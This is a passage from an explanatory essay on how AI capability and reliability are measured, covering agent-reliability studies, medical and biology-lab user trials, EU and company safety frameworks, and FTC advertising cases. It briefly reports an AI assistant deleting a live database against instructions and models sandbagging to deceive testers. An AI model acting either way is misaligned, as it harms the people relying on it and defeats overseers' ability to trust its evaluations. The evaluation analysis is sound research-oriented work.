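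Other solvers have since solved more problems on the list. The benchmark's web page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), counted 17 solved problems by 29 October, including those from Epoch AI's own runs, and credited many of the solutions to OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. These results came from different systems and methods, so they do not raise the lower bound for Astra under Epoch AI's conditions. But they show that Astra's repeated failures did not reliably indicate which problems were out of reach.

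### Accuracy has improved faster than reliability

Some researchers who argue for best-case tests have also studied how reliable agents are. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which involve airline bookings and refunds. Each agent attempted each task five times. They drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to divide reliability into four dimensions, which they measured in twelve ways.

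| Dimension | What the measures compare | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 measures) | Results, actions and costs across repeated runs | Results still vary a good deal between runs in every model |
| Robustness (3) | Accuracy before and after tool failures, changed data formats or reworded instructions | Most models cope with failures and new formats, but many stumble over rewording |
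| Predictability (3) | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success | Average confidence has become more accurate, but on GAIA agents are no better at telling which tasks they will fail |
| Safety (2) | How often agents break rules, and how serious the breaches are | The newest models break rules much less often |

The robustness score is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. An agent that solves 60% of tasks normally and 45% with reworded instructions scores 0.75. The predictability score is based on how confident the agent says it is after each task, from 0 to 100.

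The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic action. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Part of this gap may come from the way they measure consistency. For each task, the outcome measure is

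consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that fails every time. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. As a model goes from always failing a task to always solving it, its consistency on that task drops sharply before recovering. A weak model can therefore look consistent because it fails predictably, and Rabanser and colleagues note this effect on hard tasks. It may also help explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency.

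Rabanser and colleagues give a good reason to keep the measure anyway. An agent that solves the same 60% of tasks every time is easier to manage than one that solves every task 60% of the time, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it. The other dimensions do not share the measure's flaw, and robustness to rewording still varied widely between models. The evidence is also limited because Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety.

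### When one success is enough

A repeated test can be summarised by the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds or by the chance that all k succeed. If an agent completes a task a third of the time, the first figure is 70% for three independent attempts and the second is 4%. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the first, or the success rate per dollar, alongside a best-case result. The second is closer to what Rabanser and colleagues mean by reliability.

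Which figure matters depends on whether anyone can recognise a success and how much harm failures do. In the Erdős tests, Lean checks each proof, and a failed attempt wastes money but does no other harm. At least 192 attempts produced 14 successes, which is useful to a mathematician who needs one correct proof, though the same rate would be far too low for an agent that books flights. A spammer can also tolerate a low success rate. If only one app in five got past Apple's reviewers, the development and submission cost of each published app would rise from $25 to $125. That would probably deter few people, although Apple could close the accounts involved.

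By contrast, a company that lets an agent issue refunds has to pay for every mistake. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case of an AI assistant from the software company Replit, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A success under favourable conditions would have given almost no information about that risk. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but is unacceptable when it acts alone.

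## Chatbots in the hands of patients and laboratory novices

Most people who ask a chatbot for help describe a problem, read the reply and decide for themselves what to do, without software that can check the answer. The user is part of the condition c in s(M, c), because the result depends on what they type and how they interpret the answer. Their effort and skill therefore affect the score, as they did for the cashiers and students in the psychologists' studies.

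Two randomized trials published in February 2026 measured this joint performance, one with members of the public using chatbots to judge medical symptoms and the other with beginners using them to learn laboratory work. Access to a model did not improve the main result in either trial, although the models had done well when tested alone.

### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Participants read a description of an illness, written as if it were happening to them. They then chose one of five options, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led to this choice.

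Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right service. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and their combined lists became the answer key. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the key, and wrong guesses carried no penalty.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before replying) or a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and the same two questions, with no person involved.

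| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one while talking to a user | Chose the right service, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right service 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right service less than 44.2% of the time.

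The control group's odds of naming conditions correctly were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users' answers were right, about 47% of the control group's would be. In their abstract, Bean and colleagues describe the chatbot users as "no better than the control group" on both questions, which understates the control group's advantage in naming conditions. The groups did not differ reliably in their choice of service. About 43% of those answers were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the illness was.

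### What users left out and what they ignored

The 95% score fell in two steps. In conversations with users, the models named a relevant condition only about 69% of the time, and users included one in their final answers only about half as often.

The first loss came partly from what users told the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", and one seems to have withheld details on purpose to test the chatbot. The models working alone also had an easier request, since the researchers asked them outright to name the relevant conditions.

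The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. In another conversation, a model recommended calling part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

The second loss came from what users took from the replies. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Wrong guesses were not penalized, so a user who listed every condition the chatbot mentioned would have been right about 69% of the time, roughly double the actual rate. That strategy would help a real patient less, since a list that includes both a migraine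 and a brain haemorrhage does not tell them whether to call an ambulance.

The trial may overstate or understate the loss in ordinary use. Participants were given a complete written description, whereas real patients must notice their own symptoms and work out which ones matter. But real patients have more reason to persist than volunteers who received £2.25 to consider a hypothetical illness. The scenarios covered fairly common conditions, and chatbots might help more with rare ones.

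### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often test medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues picked 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the passing standard, but their scores on the questions related to a scenario were a poor predictor of how well users did on it. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right.

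Having a second model play the patient is a cheaper substitute for a human trial. The team instructed GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge and consult each of the three models. These simulated patients chose the right service 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human results.

The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. When choosing a service, they were right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, while real people given the same scenario disagreed with one another. The simulated results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard when choosing a service, and did not predict which they would find hard when naming conditions. Simulated patients who write clear messages and consistently follow advice remove much of the difficulty the trial was meant to measure.

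### Newer models and medical students

OpenAI replied that the model in the trial was out of date. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a spokesperson said the company's current models answer health questions significantly better and cited internal data showing that many new models make fewer common mistakes.

This may well be true, but it answers only part of the objection. GPT-4o already named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it worked alone, so better medical knowledge could add about five points, while people using the model scored about 60 points lower than it did alone. A newer model could narrow that gap by asking about missing symptoms or stating its main advice more clearly, but only a test with users can show whether it does.

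Tests of newer models without human users give mixed results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, correctly judged how urgently a patient needed care 63.6% of the time in a constrained format and 70.1% of the time with more natural messages. One of the constrained prompts makes the model pick one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question first. A sixth model, GPT-5.3 Instant, scored 81.5% in the natural format, 8.5 points higher than in the constrained one. An exam-style test can therefore underestimate a chatbot's performance as well as overestimate it. These scores can't be compared directly with the 56.3% from the Oxford-led trial because the cases were different.

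*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions from patients about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers, but all three models sometimes underestimated the urgency and made major safety errors, especially in the most dangerous situations. The researchers concluded that their results do not establish that patients can safely use the models without supervision.

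Users with some training may benefit more from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students, nearly all of whom had used language models before. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

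The students' result is much better than the public's, but without the model's own score on the same cases, it does not show that the gap between a model and its users has narrowed. The students could also recognise and describe the relevant findings, which the public often failed to do. Even expertise does not guarantee a gain. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

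### Beginners in a biology laboratory

The medical trial measured whether people could use good advice to make a decision, but in a laboratory they also have to carry the advice out by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates the use of AI in biology, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

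Participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made anything dangerous. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Of the 153 participants, a random 77 could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had taken a four-hour course in using language models before the random assignment, so the model users were not complete beginners at prompting.

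The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict this outcome, as described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
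| Median forecast for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of a 40% success rate with models and 30% without. Superforecasters came closest, at 16% and 8%, but they still expected models to double the success rate.

### Too few successes to tell

Nine successes among 153 people are too few to measure a model's effect. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of model users and 18.8% of the others would finish. Model users succeeded at 0.79 times the rate of the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. That range is compatible with models cutting the chance of success to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

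The other results suggest a modest benefit. Model users had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of model users succeeded at the cell-growing task, compared with 62.5% of those without a model, but Hong and colleagues did not adjust for having tested several tasks.

After seeing how few people finished, the team pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned one because it was chosen after the fact, although other versions of the model gave similar estimates.

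The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and model users had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them. These 21 results are weaker evidence than they seem because they are not independent, since anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. But they suggest that the gap between the groups might have widened if the study had lasted longer than eight weeks.

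### Why the advice did not turn into results

Some of the difficulty came from the users. Model users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, even though a model can comment on a photograph of an experiment. Beginners may also be unable to tell a wrong answer from a right one, or may not know what to ask next. Both the model users and the internet-only group rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows hand movements that text describes poorly. Between the second week and the eighth, the model users became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet-only group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

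Some of the laboratory novices' difficulty came from the models. One core task required analysing genetic sequences and choosing matching materials, and the models often got both wrong. Novices who used a model ordered their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. Unlike the medical chatbots, these models often did not have the right answer.

People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Extra use may not help, or people who were struggling may have used the models more, which would hide a real benefit. The trial randomly assigned access, not the amount of use, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

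### The same subject on a screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners similar models but only computer-based work, such as answering difficult questions and writing code. Model access raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with a model.

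Beginners with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a test of practical virology, beginners with models scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for the experts and 5.1% for beginners without models. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have held them back. Only ten beginners took the written tests, each answering many questions over two months, and another 47 people did the coding tasks.

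As in the medical trial, models often did better alone than with beginners using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and beginners using them 25.3%. The main exception was a set of very hard general questions, where beginners with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%. That exception is doubtful because a few participants had found some of the questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for that test early.

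About 83% of the beginners tried to verify what the models told them, and Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring is sound only where the model is usually right. In Hong's trial, someone who trusted the models on genetic sequences would often have ordered the wrong materials.

Beginners in the two biology studies probably gained so much on written tasks and so little in the laboratory because the work is different. A written task is finished once the model's text is good enough, but a laboratory task also needs steady hands, clean technique and the judgment to see that something has gone wrong. A weaker generation of models does not explain the gap, because both studies used models from around mid-2025.

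### The average user and the most skilled one

These trials estimate how much a model helps, on average, the kind of person who took part. That average is close to what a company needs to know if it wants to offer a health chatbot to the public. The users in the medical trial were chosen to resemble the UK's adult population, and an average over them is a form of typical performance.

A claim that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon needs a different kind of evidence, because a single very capable user could make it false. Suppose one person in a hundred can get far more out of a model than everyone else. A group of 77 has a 46% chance of including no such person (0.99^77). If it includes one, the number of successes might rise from four to five, which nobody could distinguish from luck.

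Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, which OpenAI had tried to estimate for gpt-oss by fine-tuning the model. In a post for METR, one of the trial's researchers explains that the trial measured a model's maximum ability combined with the participants' ability to use it. Both can improve after the trial ends, as people learn to prompt and other companies build tools around the model. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real task harder, so its figures could be too high or too low.

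Even for safety, the most skilled users may matter less than a larger group of beginners. Suppose 1,000 beginners and ten specialists attempt the same harmful project, with success rates of 5% and 50%. The beginners succeed 50 times and the specialists five. A model that raises the beginners' rate to 7% adds 20 successes, while one that raises the specialists' rate to 90% adds only four. But if the project is so hard that beginners never succeed, only the specialists matter. A safety case therefore has to specify which users it covers before either kind of trial can support it.

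For questions answered on a screen, the model's own score can stand in for the score a skilled user could get with it, since that user could at least pass on the model's answer. This doesn't work for laboratory tasks, because a language model cannot do them by hand. Measuring maximal performance in a laboratory means giving the model to trained biologists. According to METR's post, such trials would probably be much harder than the one with beginners. Experts are harder to recruit, and success in original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

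Even so, after forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey learned the result with beginners, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they were told to imagine a repeat in which 25% of model users and 5% of the others succeeded, the estimate was 0.7%. They expected 7% of model users to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. The same forecasters had greatly overestimated the first result, and may have overcorrected.

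The trial is slow to repeat. It took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work. METR's post proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, to check whether the quicker benchmarks used in between can be trusted. The proposal covers only releases that a developer can reverse, which leaves out open-weight models such as gpt-oss.

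## What safety rules and advertising law ask a score to show

Governments and companies have written rules about what a published score must establish, but none of the rules use the psychologists' terms. Rules about dangerous AI mostly push developers to measure maximal performance, and rules about advertising mostly push sellers to report typical performance, though the division is less clear in practice. The safety rules mostly don't specify a budget of effort, and maximal performance has no definite value without one.

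### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced *general-purpose models*, meaning models that people can use for many kinds of work. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

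Before selling a model, signatories must test it for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. In Appendix 3.2, they promise to use elicitation techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. The techniques must be at least state of the art. Examples include fine-tuning the model and giving it more computation, better tools or a better harness.

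Signatories must also at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. This applies the reasoning behind OpenAI's gpt-oss tests to every signatory. For example, a company worried about misuse by a well-funded criminal group cannot test its model with only a plain prompt.

They also have to match the "expected use context", meaning the harness and tools that the company plans for its products or that others already use with similar models. This sets a minimum standard for the harness, so that a safety test does not run on weaker software than customers get. It doesn't call for an average over users, as a measure of typical performance would. ARC Prize's harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, while OpenAI's own products keep that reasoning. A company that tested the model for danger with such a harness would fall short of the standard.

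The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes elicitation as work towards measuring the full range of abilities "that can likely be attained". This is close to maximal performance, though the word "likely" rules out extravagant budgets. The glossary also counts several versions as "the model", including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A signatory therefore could not satisfy the Code by testing only a special variant, as Meta mistakenly did for the Arena rating it advertised for Llama 4.

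### A safety margin without a number

Signatories divide each danger into levels and must show that the model is at an acceptable one. They have to add a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, for improvements after the test, and for attackers who get around the safeguards. In effect, for a level defined by a test score, the risk is acceptable without further safeguards only if

best-elicited score + margin < threshold

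Suppose the threshold is 60% and the best-elicited score is 45%. The model passes if the required safety margin is 10 points but fails if it is 20. The Code requires a margin "appropriate" to the risk and suggests considering how accurate similar assessments have been, but gives no figure. Two memory settings raised Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by 25 points, more than either margin, although many harness changes have much smaller effects.

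The resource requirement is equally vague. Testing teams must get "adequate" computing power, staff and engineering support, partly to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The only figure is 20 business days, which Samwald and colleagues consider enough time for most risks and methods.

The chapter requires signatories to decide which attackers their security should keep away from the model's weights, and its glossary describes outside criminals as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The glossary has no comparable description of the people who might misuse the model. Each signatory writes its own risk scenarios, so it largely chooses the misuser and therefore the budget B.

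Signatories have to report their choices to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models. The report must explain how the company elicited the model's capabilities, include at least five random samples from each relevant test, and describe foreseeable conditions under which the safety argument would fail. An official can therefore ask for a better test, though an outside reader may never see the details.

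One exemption gives developers a reason to want low scores. A signatory may skip independent outside evaluation if the new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks than an earlier model it has shown to be safe. If the earlier model reached 60% after weeks of elicitation and the new one reached 55% after an afternoon, the new model would seem to qualify even if it could reach 70% with equal effort. Testing the new model this lightly would breach the Code, whose elicitation rules also cover these benchmarks, but the AI Office would have to notice the difference in effort.

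The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares Appendix 3.2 with what eight developers had reported about their testing. The measures it records include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results based on five attempts per question in weapons-related tests. Both can raise a score, but readers can't tell from either how much the testers spent in total.

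### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Companies also have their own safety policies. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to measure "the full extent of model capabilities" and to design its elicitation to detect dangerous levels of capability. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

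OpenAI's framework defines the novices a model could help at its High level for biology as people with a basic relevant technical background, and it compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. It does not specify how much time or money testers must spend looking for that help. If a model sandbags, OpenAI promises either elicitation that overcomes the problem or "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would otherwise score. The framework gives no method for calculating that bound, and experiments with deliberately sandbagging models show how hard this can be.

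Results that are hard to interpret have already affected OpenAI's decisions. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, wording that suits a lower bound. Later that month, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was rewriting its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

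Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic could release a model without stronger safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a danger threshold. The phrase implies a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, is organised around published Risk Reports and includes a procedure for outside review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes such reports for their transparency but finds that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Readers therefore depend mostly on Anthropic to learn how hard it tried to elicit a dangerous ability.

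Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm. The company commits to detecting when a model reaches them, but not to any particular amount of effort in doing so. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

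The three companies may have good reasons to avoid fixed budgets. A budget set in 2025 might be far too low by 2027, and testers could treat a published budget as a target and stop when they reach it. A company could avoid both problems by reporting, after each test, how much money, staff time and computation it used.

### Testimonials and the expected result

Advertisers used impressive single examples long before AI. A weight-loss company might show a customer who lost 20 kilograms when most customers lose two. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, explains how it treats such examples in its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023).

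According to the FTC's 2009 wording, as reproduced by LegalFix, people will probably take a testimonial about a product's key feature to mean that buyers generally get the same result "in actual, albeit variable, conditions of use". An advertiser without evidence for that implication should clearly disclose "the generally expected performance in the depicted circumstances", which for the weight-loss company is the two kilograms. The advertiser needs evidence for the disclosed figure too.

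Advertisers had often used small print to warn that the results were not typical. In 2007 the FTC asked for comments on these "disclaimers of typicality" and on whether advertisers should disclose the expected result instead. The revised guides of 2009 called for disclosing the expected result. This gives buyers something close to typical performance, which they can't get from a disclaimer that an example is unusual without knowing how unusual it is.

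The phrase "depicted circumstances" matters for AI because a model's success rate depends on how it is used. The hypothetical model in the first worked example succeeds 40% of the time with a plain prompt and 70% in an agent harness, and its average over all use is 46%. The 70% figure is fair for an advertisement that clearly shows a customer using the agent harness, but not for one that would make viewers think the customer had simply typed a request.

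The guides cover endorsements, so a company's own benchmark scores fall under the FTC's broader requirement that advertisers have a reasonable basis for objective claims. Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, a law firm's summary, advises that tests should fit the specific claim and that a typical consumer should be able to expect the advertised result under normal conditions.

### Workado's 98%

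The FTC applied these principles to an AI product in April 2025. Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or a program had written a text. The company claimed the tool was over 98% accurate "across all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the FTC's notice (2025).

The FTC alleged that independent testing had found Workado's AI content detector 53% accurate on general-purpose content, and that the tool did "no better than a coin toss", the National Law Review reports. Workado had said that its training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the complaint alleged that the company had used only academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025).

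The 98% and the 53% can both be true, since a detector trained on academic abstracts could be very accurate on abstracts and useless on blog posts. Suppose it were right 98% of the time on academic text and 53% of the time on everything else. If a tenth of a customer's texts were academic, it would be right on 57.5% of all the customer's texts (9.8 + 47.7). The advertised figure would measure only the tool's performance on academic text, its best subject, and a blogger couldn't use it to judge how well the tool works on blog posts.

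The FTC gives the 53% as accuracy on general-purpose content, while Inside Global Tech describes it as accuracy on non-academic text written by AI. The difference matters because a tool that labelled every text as AI-written would score 100% on AI-written text while misclassifying every human-written text. A useful accuracy claim therefore has to include the proportion of human and AI texts in the test.

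The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the final order to 28 August 2025. The order bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detection products without "competent and reliable evidence" that they are as accurate as claimed. The standard for such evidence is still developing, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), though the law firm expects it to include information about how the company trained and tested the model. The FTC could reach its view without settling the details of that standard, because almost no reasonable choice of general text would have raised the measured accuracy from 53% to 98%.

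### Declared accuracy in the EU

Article 15 of the AI Act sets accuracy requirements for *high-risk systems*, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. Providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, maintain it over the system's life, and state the level and the metrics in the instructions for use.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

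A declared accuracy level depends on the test used to measure it. A provider could test recruitment software on complete, neatly written CVs and declare 95%, although many real applicants submit scans and incomplete histories. Article 13 partly addresses this problem by requiring the instructions to give the accuracy that users can expect and any known circumstances that could affect it. This brings the declaration closer to s(M, c) than a bare percentage. But the Act does not require an average weighted by actual use, so the declared figure may still differ from typical performance.

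Unlike the FTC's rules, Article 15 requires providers to measure and declare accuracy even if they never advertise it.

### Who gains from the error

Safety rules guard against scores that are too low and advertising law against scores that are too high, because developers gain from both errors. A low score on a biological weapons test lets a developer release a model with fewer safeguards, while a high score on a programming test helps it sell the model.

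A careful advertiser and a safety reviewer would also adjust a score in opposite directions. For the hypothetical model that solved 70 of 100 held-out tasks in its agent harness, the advertiser would claim about 62% to allow for random error, while the reviewer would raise the 70% to allow for anything the testers did not try.

A claim that a model can't do something can also be harder for outsiders to check than a claim about its typical accuracy. Workado's critics needed only the product and some ordinary texts. If the tool had been 98% accurate and its errors independent, the chance of five or more mistakes in ten texts would have been less than one in a million. One success would disprove a claim that a model can't do something, but finding it may require a version that doesn't refuse requests, a large computing budget or permission to fine-tune. The Code makes this easier by requiring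 signatories to give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

Companies often publish both kinds of score for the same model. If a developer advertises a model with a high score from an elaborate harness but tests it for danger with a plain one, both scores may be accurate and still favour the company. The Code's rule about matching the expected use context gives the AI Office grounds to object. Advertising law has no equivalent rule that lets a buyer demand the conditions of the safety test.

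### Safeguards fail at their weakest point

Some scores in safety work are dangerous when they are inflated. For example, a company that overstates how often its filter blocks harmful requests makes the model look safer than it is, an error similar to Workado's.

The relevant measure of a safeguard is its lowest performance against a determined attacker, so an average is again not much help. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Testers therefore have to search for the filter's failures as hard as they search for a model's abilities. Appendix 3.3 of the Code requires tests of safeguards "under adversarial pressure", such as attempts to trick the model or to remove its refusals by fine-tuning.

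### Safety claims about everyday behaviour

A developer might claim that its chatbot rarely invents facts or rarely discourages seriously ill people from seeking help. These are safety claims, but they concern what the model usually does, like courtesy in Cronbach's example.

The Code lists *propensities* that can create risk, including hallucination, discrimination and a "lack of performance reliability". Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to elicit propensities as well as capabilities. Elicitation makes sense when testers are looking for a hidden tendency to deceive, but it is less helpful for everyday errors, because the worst answer a skilled tester can extract is little evidence of how often ordinary users get a bad one.

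Estimating a rare error requires many realistic conversations. If testers find no failures in 3,000 of them, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about one in 1,000. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 conversations would have a 74% chance of showing no failures in that test. Over ten million conversations a day, it would fail about 1,000 times.

Monitoring after release is therefore better suited to such claims. The Code suggests user feedback, incident reports and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. These methods cover real use, but they miss errors that users do not recognise. In the medical trial, a participant told to lie down in a dark room had no obvious way to know the advice was wrong. Developers of open-weight models cannot inspect logs on other people's computers, so they must rely on public forums, reports and outside studies.

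Two of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement similarly concern average results in daily work. A model reaches the High level when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. One definition of the Critical level is progress at five times the 2024 speed, sustained for several months. A single impressive demonstration would not meet either threshold, and both also depend on how well staff use the model.

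### A claim that a model did something once

In the opposite case, a vendor claims that its model "can" do something because it did it once. The CRUX agent published an iPhone app, and Astra disproved an open Erdős conjecture within its $300 budget. Both statements are true, but neither gives a success rate.

Under the FTC's reasoning about testimonials, viewers will probably take a prominent example as a sign of what they can expect. An advertiser who used the Erdős result to sell mathematical help would face less legal risk by adding that Astra solved two of the 68 problems under the official limits. Judging by its guides and the Workado case, the FTC has not decided how this reasoning applies to a developer's own demonstration. But a company would take a legal risk by relying on the word "can" if the rest of the advertisement suggested routine success.

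In a safety report, the same success rate could mislead in the other direction. Suppose a model broke into a hardened computer system in two of 68 attempts. Reporting only "3%" might sound reassuring, although an attacker could run all 68 attempts and keep the two that worked. The developer could no longer claim that the model was unable to break into a hardened system. Whether the model had reached OpenAI's Critical level would still depend on the details, since one of that level's two definitions for cybersecurity requires working attacks on "many" such systems.
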